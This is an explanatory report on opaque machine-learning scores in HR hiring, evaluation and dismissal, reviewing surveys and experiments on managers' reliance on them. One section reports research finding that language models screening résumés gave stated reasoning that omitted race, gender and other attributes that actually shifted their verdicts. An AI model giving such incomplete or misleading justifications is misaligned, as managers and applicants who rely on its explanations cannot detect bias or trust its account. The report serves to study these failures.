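# Black-box models in human resource management: why managers follow scores they cannot interpret

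## What makes an HR model a black box, and for whom?

Human resource management (HRM) is the work of recruiting, assessing, paying, promoting and dismissing an organisation's staff. Employers have long used tests, forms and rating scales for this work. Many now also use machine-learning models, which derive their rule from past examples instead of following one that somebody wrote down. Here, a "score" means any output that such a model gives a manager about a person, whether a number, a rank, a label or a recommendation.

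A model is a black box to a user who cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. The process may be secret, too technical for that user, or too complex for anyone to follow. The manager who signs an HR decision often cannot tell how the model produced the score, so the model is a black box to that manager.

The line manager supervises the employee or will supervise the new hire. The HR department is a separate office that runs the procedure and often chooses the software. A vendor is an outside company that builds, trains or runs the model. An externally sourced element is any part of the decision, such as what counts as a good employee, that a vendor or anyone else outside the employer has set.

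### How a model produces a score

Developers begin with records of people whose outcome they already know, such as old applications, interview recordings or performance reviews. They choose a target, which is what the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to bring its outputs for the old cases as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The model can then process a new person's data and produce a score. The employer advances, flags or rejects the person depending on whether the score passes a set value, called the threshold. *Can HR adapt to the paradoxes of artificial intelligence?* (Charlwood and Guenole, 2022) describes this as prediction within a classification scheme, expensive to get right the first time and very cheap for each further case.

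Personnel files don't record who is a good employee, so developers train the model to predict a proxy, such as a supervisor's rating, how long a person stayed, or whether an applicant was invited to interview. The same applications will produce a different model for each proxy. Charlwood and Guenole recount an ethnographic study of a graduate-hiring tool at a multinational company, whose developers wanted to exclude HR specialists and work from the data alone. The specialists argued that without their knowledge nobody could determine which aspects of performance the tool should predict, and they prevailed.

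Past data also shape the score. Amazon trained a hiring tool on records from male-dominated technical roles, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women". Amazon dropped the tool, and the press reported the case in 2018. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), which retells the case, tested twelve newer models and found that recent ones had largely shed explicit gender and race bias, but that an applicant's educational background still affected the results. The Amazon case is therefore no guide to the specific faults of current products, but models can still learn bias from past data. Gaps in the data also affect scores. Charlwood and Guenole mention a candidate with a speech impediment in an automated video interview. If the training recordings included nobody similar, the model has no sound basis for classifying this person, and a manager who receives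 only a number may have no way to notice.

### Two hundred résumés and two labels

Suppose an employer receives 200 résumés for one post. The figures that follow are an invented illustration. A vendor has trained a model on earlier pairs of job descriptions and résumés, using as its target whether a recruiter invited the applicant. The model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts which belonged together in the training data get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity between a job description *j* and a résumé *r* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

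s(j, r) = (j · r) / (‖j‖ ‖r‖)

The result is 1 when both vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The three best applicants score 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78, and the threshold falls between the second and third.

The line manager's screen labels two applicants "recommended" and 198 "not recommended". The scores of the first and second applicants differ by 0.02 and those of the second and third by only 0.01, yet the first two share a label and the third gets the opposite one. On the screen, the third applicant looks the same as the 200th. The HR department may have drawn the line there because the team had time for two interviews, but the manager cannot tell from the screen whether the labels reflect that limit or a real difference in suitability.

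The manager also cannot see what the number measures. A similarity of 0.81 measures how closely a résumé matches the job description, based on which applicants recruiters invited in the past. It is not an 81 per cent chance of doing the job well, because the calculation used no records of anyone's work. The score also does not show which passages in the résumé raised it, or by how much.

Other designs show managers similar results but produce them differently. *FAIRE* (2025) tested résumé screening by having a large language model either score each résumé against the job description on several dimensions or rank batches of five by overall strength. With batch ranking, a manager also needs to know that an applicant's rank depends on the other four in the batch.

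### Secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine learning distinguished three sources of it that earlier debate had treated as one. John Danaher's *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) explains them plainly, calling them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. A model's owner may want to protect a valuable product from competitors or stop people from gaming it. Applicants who knew which phrases raised the similarity score could paste them into their applications. Danaher thinks this source of opacity should, in principle, be the easiest to deal with, because people can disclose what they have deliberately hidden, if only to an independent auditor. Vendors' trade secrets make disclosure harder in practice.

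Secrecy can hide what a model leaves out as well as how it calculates a score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. The score did not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges had to consider it separately, and Rudin suspected that many did not know this. A line manager who wants to correct a score faces the same difficulty, because they may not know what it leaves out.

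The second source of opacity is the manager's own lack of technical knowledge. Most managers would not understand a vendor's model even if the vendor published all its code. Langer and König point out in *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity* that even a linear regression, which does little more than multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, can be opaque to somebody with no background in statistics. Education is the obvious remedy, but they note that its effect on how people use such systems at work is still unknown.

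Complexity is the source of opacity that affects even experts. Langer and König illustrate it with software that scores recorded job interviews. One subsystem extracts words and nonverbal behaviour from the video, and another separates more suitable from less suitable applicants, so explaining one may leave the other opaque. Every word, video frame and second of audio can supply inputs, which the software condenses into quantities with no direct everyday meaning. A neural network then combines these quantities. Its developers choose the initial structure, but the training procedure sets the weights, and the patterns inside the trained network need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as "confident" or "well prepared". A system with hand-written rules, such as a simple shift scheduler, is usually much less opaque in this way.

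Rudin counts only two of the three. She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, which leaves out the untrained reader. This narrower definition is sensible for her purpose, which is to decide which models society should use for serious decisions. But under it, a published regression with ten terms would count as transparent even to a manager who cannot read it. A report on what managers do with scores therefore has to consider the reader's knowledge as well.

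The categories also overlap. Langer and König count a developer's choice of a better-performing model over a more transparent one as intentional opacity. But disclosing the model would not remove this opacity, because the model is too complex for people to trace how it reaches a score.

### Clear to the vendor, closed to the line manager

Langer and König define opacity in algorithm-based HRM in three parts: the inputs are unknown or not understandable, the relations between inputs and outputs are hidden, and there is no further explanation for a given output. They place opacity and transparency at opposite ends of a continuum, which helps because a system can be opaque in some of these ways and not others. In the résumé example, the line manager knows the inputs, a job description and a pile of résumés, but doesn't know how they relate to the outputs and gets no explanation for a given output.

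Opacity also depends on the person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Taken strictly, "all" would make almost every computer opaque to almost everyone. Zednik avoids this by tying relevance to the person's role. In his example of a bank's loan-risk model, a teller who enters data has to know what kind of data goes in and which output to pass on, while an engineer who repairs the model needs to know about the variables in between. The model is not opaque to either of them merely because they lack the other's knowledge.

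In the résumé example, knowledge might plausibly be divided like this:

| | Vendor | HR department | Line manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and target | Knows both | Knows the outline from the vendor's documents | Does not know |
| Calculation of the score | Has the code and the weights | Does not know | Does not know |
| The 200 individual scores | Can see them | Can see them | Sees only labels |
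| Threshold | Knows the value | Set it, or accepted the vendor's setting | Does not know |

If the vendor's model is a short weighted sum, the first column describes a transparent system. A neural network is not quite transparent in the same way, because someone can have its weights without understanding what they do together. Zednik observes that developers, who normally have access to the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

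Langer and König name five groups of stakeholders. Users are the HR staff and general managers who work with the scores. Affected people are applicants and employees. Deployers are the organisations that offer such systems and the decision-makers inside the employer who adopt them. Developers build and maintain the systems, and regulators include works councils, lawyers and policy-makers. Opacity affects each group differently. Applicants cannot judge whether a rejection was fair, and deployers may be unable to tell whether the system complies with the law. Opacity also makes it harder for developers to trace failures and for auditors to test for discrimination. Users have difficulty deciding how much weight a score deserves and then explaining the result to an applicant or a superior. Opacity can have advantages too. A single label saves busy managers from having to read through the details,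 and secrecy keeps applicants from tailoring their answers.

The reference to time in Humphreys' analysis matters because models can change. Langer and König distinguish systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning from new data. An HR department that understood a continuously learning model in spring may no longer understand it in autumn. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) likewise adopts a definition in which the black box problem arises when the reasons for a decision are not "currently understandable" to the relevant stakeholders. It includes designers among the people to whom a system can be opaque.

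### Language models and the reasons they produce

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. An employer can give it a résumé and a job description and ask for a verdict with reasons. The model often generates a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before its answer. This seems much better than a bare "not recommended", since every output comes with an explanation.

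The explanation, however, is more output from the same model, not a log of the computation that led to the verdict. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, notes that users tend to assume the visible reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answer, and collects substantial evidence that it often does not.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading model, selected Black and female candidates for interview at rates 10 to 11 per cent higher. On the 63 résumés where changing the signal changed the decision, the model's stated reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. The test did not reproduce a whole hiring process, and it typically left out detailed job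 descriptions.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for unstated influences, using seven models and 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They altered one attribute at a time and flagged those that significantly shifted decisions but were cited in the model's reasoning in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In the hiring task, the flagged attributes changed acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Some of these effects are uncertain, because a third of the effects detected across all tasks had confidence intervals that included zero. The models also often cited the attributes that influenced them. Spanish language ability, for instance, was a largely unstated influence in one model, but the other six cited it too often for the researchers to flag it.

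Stated reasons therefore have some value, but they can be incomplete, and a manager can't tell from a single case whether they are. Arcuschin and colleagues found the omissions by comparing hundreds of altered pairs, whereas a manager has one résumé and one plausible explanation. Their clearest example is a loan task in which adding one sentence about religion reversed the decision. The stated reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

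Asking a model for reasons can evidently change its verdict, in either direction, without the stated reasons accounting for everything that went into it. When Karvonen and Marks put a real company's description into the prompt and asked for a plain yes or no, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 per cent. Asking for reasoning first removed the measurable gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés from a Singaporean setting and report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking for explanations may amplify bias.

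Karvonen and Marks suggest that stated reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. Résumé screening is different, because a model can easily produce a respectable justification for either verdict. Unfaithful reasoning remains a concern in newer work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports examples from a reasoning model in which the text named a wrong cause, and others in which it said nothing false but left out an important part of the decision. These are individual examples and don't show how often this happens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that such reasoning is not a sufficient explanation without additional verification. A language model can therefore remain a black box to the line manager even when it appears to explain its decisions.

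### Following, overriding and reviewing a score

An override is a manager's decision that differs from the score's recommendation. The line manager in the example would override the score by inviting the third applicant, whether or not the decision turned out well.

Overreliance is following a wrong score when the person could have known it was wrong. Suppose the job requires a licence and the second applicant's résumé states that the licence has expired. A manager who still invites the applicant because of the label is overrelying on the score. If the résumé had contained a convincing lie about the licence, the manager would have followed a wrong score without overrelying on it.

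Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject advice from a model that is more accurate than their own judgement. Identifying it requires comparing the accuracy of the model and the person over many cases, not just one override, because even a generally accurate model is wrong about some applicants. Langer and König describe a similar pair, over-trust and under-trust, and attribute both to the difficulty of forming adequate trust in a system whose workings one cannot see.

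Human review means that a person with the authority to change the outcome checks a score. A recruiter who rereads an applicant's résumé is doing human review if they can move that applicant onto the interview list, but not if they may only confirm that the software ran correctly.

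## Where do opaque scores enter hiring, evaluation and dismissal?

In hiring, employers mostly use scores to choose which candidates the line manager meets. In evaluation and dismissal, the manager already knows the person and weighs the score against that knowledge. Employers also differ in which steps they automate and how much of the result they share with the manager.

### Hiring

Sourcing means finding candidates before anyone has applied. A recruiter enters a job description, and a model ranks the profiles in a professional database by estimated fit. The recruiter reads from the top and writes to perhaps thirty people. The line manager usually sees only those who replied. Nobody has formally rejected the person ranked 400th, but that person never hears of the job, and the employer has no application to review later. The same happens when an online platform's model chooses which users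 see a job advertisement. The employer cannot see who else would have applied if the advertisement had reached them.

Résumé screening covers people who have already applied, and the main argument for automating it is the number of applications. NewsNation's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* cites an average of 11,000 a minute on the networking site LinkedIn, up more than 45 per cent in a year. The model outputs a number or a label, as with the 200 résumés above. Many systems also apply fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit. The HR department can read these written rules, but the line manager may not be able to tell from the screen whether a rule or the model rejected an applicant. The 198 "not recommended" applications normally stay in the employer's database, where a manager with access could open them, although the label is meant to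 make that unnecessary.

Applicants who pass may then take an online test or record answers to interview questions. The model scores each quality it is supposed to measure, such as numerical reasoning or communication, often as a percentile, which is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. The vendor often chooses that group. A candidate at the 70th percentile of everyone who ever took the vendor's test could still be the weakest of this employer's applicants. The manager typically receives a short profile of each person above the threshold and sometimes the recording, which lets the manager judge the answers directly. Managers do not usually receive recordings of people below the threshold.

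Finally, the system may combine the results into one ranking. Suppose one applicant scores 80 on the test and 60 in the interview, and another scores 60 and 76. If both parts count equally, the first applicant leads 70 to 68. If the test counts for 30 per cent and the interview for 70, the second leads 71.2 to 66. The manager sees both finalists and can read their files but, without knowing the weights, can't tell whether the order reflects a difference between the applicants or a setting in the software.

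The losses at each step add up. If each of three filters lets through 80 per cent of the suitable people who reach it, about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) get as far as the line manager. The manager will soon find out if a recommended applicant turns out badly, but will almost never learn that a rejected applicant would have done well, because that person now works somewhere else. Experience therefore gives managers a lopsided picture of how accurate a score is, unless the employer deliberately interviews or hires some of the people the model rejected.

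It is hard to say how many employers hire this way. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,000 American HR employees, in which 73 per cent said they used AI in hiring decisions. The company sells résumé services, so it stands to gain if job seekers worry about this. The figure also combines employers whose model rejects applicants with those whose recruiters use AI to summarise résumés that they then read.

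### Evaluation

Evaluation begins with activity data. *Worker management through AI*, an information sheet from EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes systems that collect data on workers and their tasks, often in real time, and use it to allocate work and assess performance. In a call centre, the raw data might be the number of calls an employee took, how long each lasted and how customers rated it. A manager can understand and check these figures.

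The next step turns counts into a productivity metric, which can hide details the manager needs to judge performance. Suppose an employee takes fewer calls than their colleagues because they handle the most difficult complaints. A manager who sees "31 calls, average 14 minutes" can allow for that. If the screen shows only "efficiency 62" or "rank 17 of 20", the manager has to guess whether the system has already allowed for it.

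How much an opaque score matters depends on how it is used. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) distinguish dashboards that managers interpret, systems that propose actions for managers to approve, and systems that act with little or no human intervention. They judge that most systems now in use assist managers or make proposals to them. With these systems, managers remain formally in charge, whether or not they follow the proposals.

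Managers now also use language models to draft performance reviews. The manager supplies notes and metrics, and the model returns several paragraphs of appraisal. Unlike a stranger's résumé, this text can be compared with what the manager remembers of the employee's year. The manager will probably notice a false statement, but an omission is harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a project that went well in February, the manager has to remember it unprompted.

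Recommendations on promotion and pay often build on these earlier outputs. The model may return a list of people "ready for promotion" or suggest a pay rise for each employee. A poor productivity figure can then count twice, once directly and once through the review it has already influenced. The main score may also come from an outside vendor, as it did for Houston's schoolteachers. Line managers see what the system recommends for their own teams, but a director filling a post from several departments may see only the list. The director then doesn't see the employees left off it, as happens with rejected applicants.

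### Dismissal

A performance flag is the mildest form of score that bears on dismissal. The system flags an employee whose figures have stayed below a threshold or are predicted to fall below one. The line manager receives the employee's name, sometimes with a draft warning or a performance improvement plan, which sets targets the employee must meet to keep the job. The manager will then look closely at this employee's work and may well find faults. A colleague just above the threshold, whose work may be no better, does not get the same scrutiny.

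In layoffs, the employer decides how many posts to cut and the model ranks the staff. If the employer cuts 12 posts out of 100 instead of 10, two more people fall below the cutoff even though their work has not changed. Falling below the cutoff therefore does not mean that someone performs badly. Senior management or the HR department may hold the full ranking while each line manager gets only the names from their own team. A manager who wants to defend one of them then cannot tell how narrowly that person missed the cutoff, or who would have to go instead.

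In automatic termination, the system itself ends the work by closing an account, cancelling shifts or sending a notice. The line manager may learn of it afterwards, and a delivery or ride-hailing platform may have no line manager at all. Some laws restrict such decisions, but weaker versions exist in ordinary workplaces. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025. Seven per cent of workers said that a system could automatically cancel or suspend their shifts if their performance rating fell too low, ranging from 1 per cent in Finland to 16 per cent in Spain. These figures cover lost shifts rather than dismissal, and they don't show how many workers had lost shifts this way, because interviewers asked only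 whether it could happen.

### What managers told the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Most other surveys ask workers or firms in general. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Each manager reported which of 15 kinds of software their firm used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

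According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of managers in the United States said that their firm had at least one of the 15 tools. The average for the four European countries was 79 per cent, with 81 in France, 78 in both Germany and Spain, and 76 in Italy. In Japan the figure was 40 per cent. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76 per cent of American managers said their firm had ten or more of the tools, while European firms most often had between three and five.

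The gap is widest for the tools closest to the decisions described above. Four of the 15 tools count as evaluation: software that sets targets, rewards good performance, sanctions poor performance or keeps a leaderboard. In Europe, 35 per cent of firms had at least one of these four, ranging from 27 per cent in Italy to 40 per cent in France. In Japan, 11 per cent did. In the United States, adoption averaged 90 per cent across the instruction, monitoring and evaluation categories. Firms in all six countries were less likely to use software to sanction poor performance than to reward good performance, with overall rates of 14 and 23 per cent.

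The OECD counted any software that fully or partly automates a manager's task, including software that only collects data about workers or does not use machine learning. These figures therefore do not show how widely black-box models are used. They include, for example, leaderboards that add up each person's sales, a calculation anyone can follow. None of the 15 tools concerns hiring, and the only one close to dismissal is software for sanctioning poor performance.

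Sixty per cent of the managers who use such tools said that their decisions had improved, crediting better information, greater speed and more autonomy. The managers were judging their own work, and the survey could not check their answers against the results of their decisions. American managers commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, whereas those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

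Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools also reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28 per cent of all managers using the tools, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. Some 27 per cent of users said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share named poor protection of workers' health. The question also covered software for coordinating work in general, so the 27 per cent may include managers who could not follow a shift planner rather than a performance score. But the share who cannot follow the logic could well be higher, because managers who wrongly believe they understand a score would not have reported this problem.

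### Why European estimates run from 14.5 to 79 per cent

De Micheli and colleagues compare the OECD's results with three other 2024 surveys and conclude that the evidence doesn't allow a clear benchmark for the EU. The European Working Conditions Survey, run by the EU agency Eurofound, and the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, are surveys of workers, while EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2024* is a survey of workplaces.

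| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, four EU countries | Mid-level managers in firms with 20 or more employees | Any of 15 software tools | 79% of firms |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Digital tools used at their workplace for any of six management tasks, including hiring | 51.3% of workers |
| Working Conditions Survey, as analysed by De Micheli and colleagues | Workers | A computer program monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets working times | 42.3% of workers |
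| EU-OSHA | The person who knows most about health and safety, in workplaces with five or more employees | Systems that allocate work or monitor workers | 14.5% of workplaces |

The estimates differ partly because one survey counts firms and another counts workers. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large firm uses such software, then 10 per cent of the firms use it but 91 per cent of the workers are in a firm that does. The real gap between large and small firms is narrower, but large firms still use these systems more. In EU-OSHA's survey, 28 per cent of large companies used them, compared with 13 per cent of the smallest. The OECD excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees.

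The wording of survey questions matters at least as much. The OECD's figure for German firms is 78 per cent, while EU-OSHA's is 16.5 per cent. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap to the OECD's broader question, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that the OECD's definition combines harmless time recording with intrusive surveillance. But a broader question cannot explain why countries rank differently from one survey to another. Danish workers report the most algorithmic management of any country in the Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1 per cent, but in the Eurobarometer their figure is 47 per cent, below the EU average.

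Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which presents the first findings of the Working Conditions Survey, reports that a program decides some element of work for 26 per cent of workers, whereas De Micheli and colleagues calculate 42.3 per cent from the same survey. The gap is probably due to different cut-offs. Eurofound's figures for the separate practices include only workers who said that these affected them "to a large or some extent", and the higher total may include weaker answers.

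Survey answers also depend on what the respondent can know. A health and safety specialist may not know which ranking the HR department buys. Workers notice when an app assigns their shifts, but may never learn that their manager looked at a score before deciding on their pay. Surveys of workers are therefore likely to miss some of the scores that only managers see.

The narrower questions are more useful than the totals for understanding scores about people. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked about tasks that a system performs with little or no human input. Twelve per cent of EU workers said that a system automatically ranks them against colleagues, and 13 per cent said that it awards them points or prizes for performance. According to Eurofound, a program monitors the performance of 17 per cent of workers, and of 35 per cent in financial services. These numbers are much lower than 79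 per cent, but they don't measure how many of the rankings come from a model the manager cannot follow.

### Chatbots in personnel decisions

Managers can now get a score without a vendor's HR product, by pasting an employee's figures into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT and asking whether the employee deserves a rise. The manager knows what data went in, which most users of a vendor's model do not. But nobody has defined what the score should measure or what threshold it must meet, and the HR department may not know that the manager consulted a chatbot. *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, warns that managers may be doing this more than their employers realise.

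Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports on a June 2025 poll of 1,342 American managers. Sixty-five per cent used AI at work, and 94 per cent of those, or about 61 per cent of the whole sample, used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Within this smaller group, 78 per cent used AI to determine raises, 77 per cent promotions, 66 per cent layoffs (about 40 per cent of all the managers polled) and 64 per cent dismissals. Ninety-one per cent of the group used it to assess performance and 88 per cent to draft improvement plans. Among all the managers who used AI at work, the main tool was ChatGPT for 53 per cent, Microsoft's Copilot for 29 per cent and Google's Gemini for 16 per cent.

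Some managers let AI make decisions without human input. Five per cent said that they do this all the time, 16 per cent often and 24 per cent sometimes. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) reported that 20 per cent let AI decide, which leaves out those who answered "sometimes".

Resume Builder sells résumé services, which is one reason to treat its survey with caution. The polling platform Pollfish conducted the survey online and admitted only managers with a household income of at least $75,000, an associate degree or more and a workplace with more than 11 employees. The published method does not include a response rate. The questions were also vague. NewsNation points out that the poll does not distinguish a manager who has AI organise the metrics for a review from one who asks it "Should I fire Steve?" Only the second manager receives a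 score in the sense used here.

A newer poll, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), concentrates on layoffs. ResumeTemplates.com, another seller of résumé services, surveyed 1,000 American managers through Pollfish in July 2026. All of them worked at companies with more than 500 employees and already used AI for decisions about their staff. Fifty-nine per cent used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 58 per cent to help decide whom to fire. Because the sample excluded other managers, the title is wrong about managers in general. The trade publication HR Dive described the participants only as managers who use AI at work, which makes the result sound much broader than it is. The difference from the 66 per cent of 2025 does not show a decline, because the two polls drew on different groups.

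In the 2026 poll, 43 per cent said they at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision without human review, and 17 per cent did so often or all the time. Yet 91 per cent said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, which they can do only if they review it. Unreviewed decisions were most common among managers who trusted the tool. Of those very confident in its layoff decisions, 80 per cent let it decide alone at least occasionally, compared with 14 per cent of those not very confident. Trust may lead managers to stop checking, or managers who have stopped checking may prefer to believe that the tool is trustworthy.

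Of the managers who used AI for layoffs, 80 per cent said they had it consider performance and productivity scores, so one system's score often becomes another's input. Fifty-seven per cent had it consider attendance, 42 per cent salary or cost, 31 per cent sick days or medical leave, and 14 per cent age. When asked whether their company had tested the AI for bias, 23 per cent of all participants said it had not and 35 per cent did not know.

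## Do people follow scores they cannot interpret?

Most managers in the 2026 layoff poll said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, but a poll cannot show whether they would. Watching them at work would not show this either, because a manager who agrees with a score might have made the same decision without it. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they give only some people a score, or vary what the score recommends, and measure how much people follow it by how much their decisions change.

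### Biased recommendations and equally qualified candidates

Human review is supposed to catch a model's mistakes, including its biases. A University of Washington press release cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works by giving a résumé-screening task to people in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their analysis covers 528 people and 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid and high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were badly paid and low-status, such as housekeeper.

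Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All were men, and their names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled their race. The researchers had tested the work histories beforehand to make sure these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the AI never recommended him. Anyone who avoided him had to choose either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others. A person choosing at random among the four would pick two White candidates half the time.

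Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. A neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés by similarity to the job description, then copied the models' average preference for White candidates. They also created a version that favoured non-White candidates just as strongly.

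The table gives the predicted probability that a participant would choose a White majority, from a statistical model fitted to 1,526 choices.

| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
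| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference without AI, but when given a moderately biased AI they reproduced its bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the simulated AI favoured White candidates about 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Their choices differed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was total, and even then they moved most of the way towards the recommendations. Some of the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. For low-status jobs, for example, choices made with an AI that moderately favoured White candidates did not differ significantly from those made with a neutral one.

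The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. Their probability of choosing a White majority for a high-status job fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched the common stereotype, with White men in the well-paid jobs and other men in the badly paid ones, but by 49 points when an equally severe bias contradicted it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar prejudice more easily. This part of their analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to be sceptical of managers who say they would simply override bad advice.

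The researchers also tested a possible remedy, an implicit-association test, in which a person sorts words and pictures at speed. The sorting times indicate how strongly the person links, say, White people with high status. Some participants took the test before screening the résumés and others afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13 per cent more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The University of Washington reports this as a 13 per cent drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. The order of the tasks significantly affected the gap between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The estimate also averages over choices made with and without AI, so it does not show that the test made anyone less inclined to follow the AI.

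The 90 per cent figure applies only to a severely biased AI and high-status jobs. It also does not show how often recruiters follow AI, because the participants were not a sample of recruiters and many had little or no experience of hiring. Without any AI, 49 per cent would have chosen a White majority, so the recommendations changed that probability by about 41 points.

Following the AI in this experiment also did not lower the quality of the choice. With four equally good candidates and limited time, a participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break the tie. This was not overreliance as defined above, because no recommended candidate was the wrong choice. The result should still concern employers, because a reviewer with no racial preference can pass on a model's bias without any single decision looking like a mistake. The result does not show how people would behave if the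 AI recommended a visibly weaker candidate. The researchers discarded 15 per cent of the original 2,300 trials because the participant had chosen the unsuitable candidate, and a further 429 because of an error in how often the simulated AI recommended each group.

### Advice to punish more harshly

In *Fired by an algorithm?*, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) tested how people respond to deliberately wrong advice. Their participants were 76 final-year students of HR management at a European university who had each completed six months of an apprenticeship. Each judged five invented cases of misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4: no consequence, verbal counselling, written warning, suspension with an improvement plan, and dismissal. The 31 students in one group decided alone. The other 45 saw a suggestion from what they believed was an algorithm trained on more than 1,000 real disciplinary cases.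 The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made four of the five harsher than the verdict of six HR professionals.

| Case | HR professionals | "Algorithm" | Students' average without advice | Students' average with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
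| Racial discrimination, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Sexual harassment, not yet proven | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

Students with advice were significantly harsher in every case. They also finished the whole task faster, in 104 seconds on average compared with 133 for students without advice.

The size of the effect varied widely between cases. When the algorithm suggested suspending someone for being late twice, the average rose by about half a point, but the median student still chose verbal counselling, as in the group without advice. The students evidently knew what penalty a second late arrival deserves. The unproven accusation was much harder to judge, and the median went from no consequence to dismissal. At least 23 of the 45 students chose to dismiss a man whose case was still under investigation, so the match between their average of 3.03 and the professionals' verdict of suspension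 is misleading.

Bartosiak and Modlinski call this "algorithmic conformism", but their design allows other explanations. Students who rejected the suggestion had to enter their own verdict, so accepting it was less work. Also, only the version with advice addressed the student in the first person, as if in conversation. And students who hear that a suggestion rests on 1,000 real cases may, sensibly for beginners, treat it as information about what employers normally do. The sample was small and the experiment predates today's chatbots, but the later results of Wilson and colleagues are consistent with its findings.

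### Recruiters with better and worse tools

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested working recruiters on a task with objectively correct answers. The two experiments above had neither. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience and asked each to judge 44 applications for a software job that required mathematics. He built the applications from the records of an OECD survey that tested people's skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. The recruiters had to decide which candidates were above a certain level of ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

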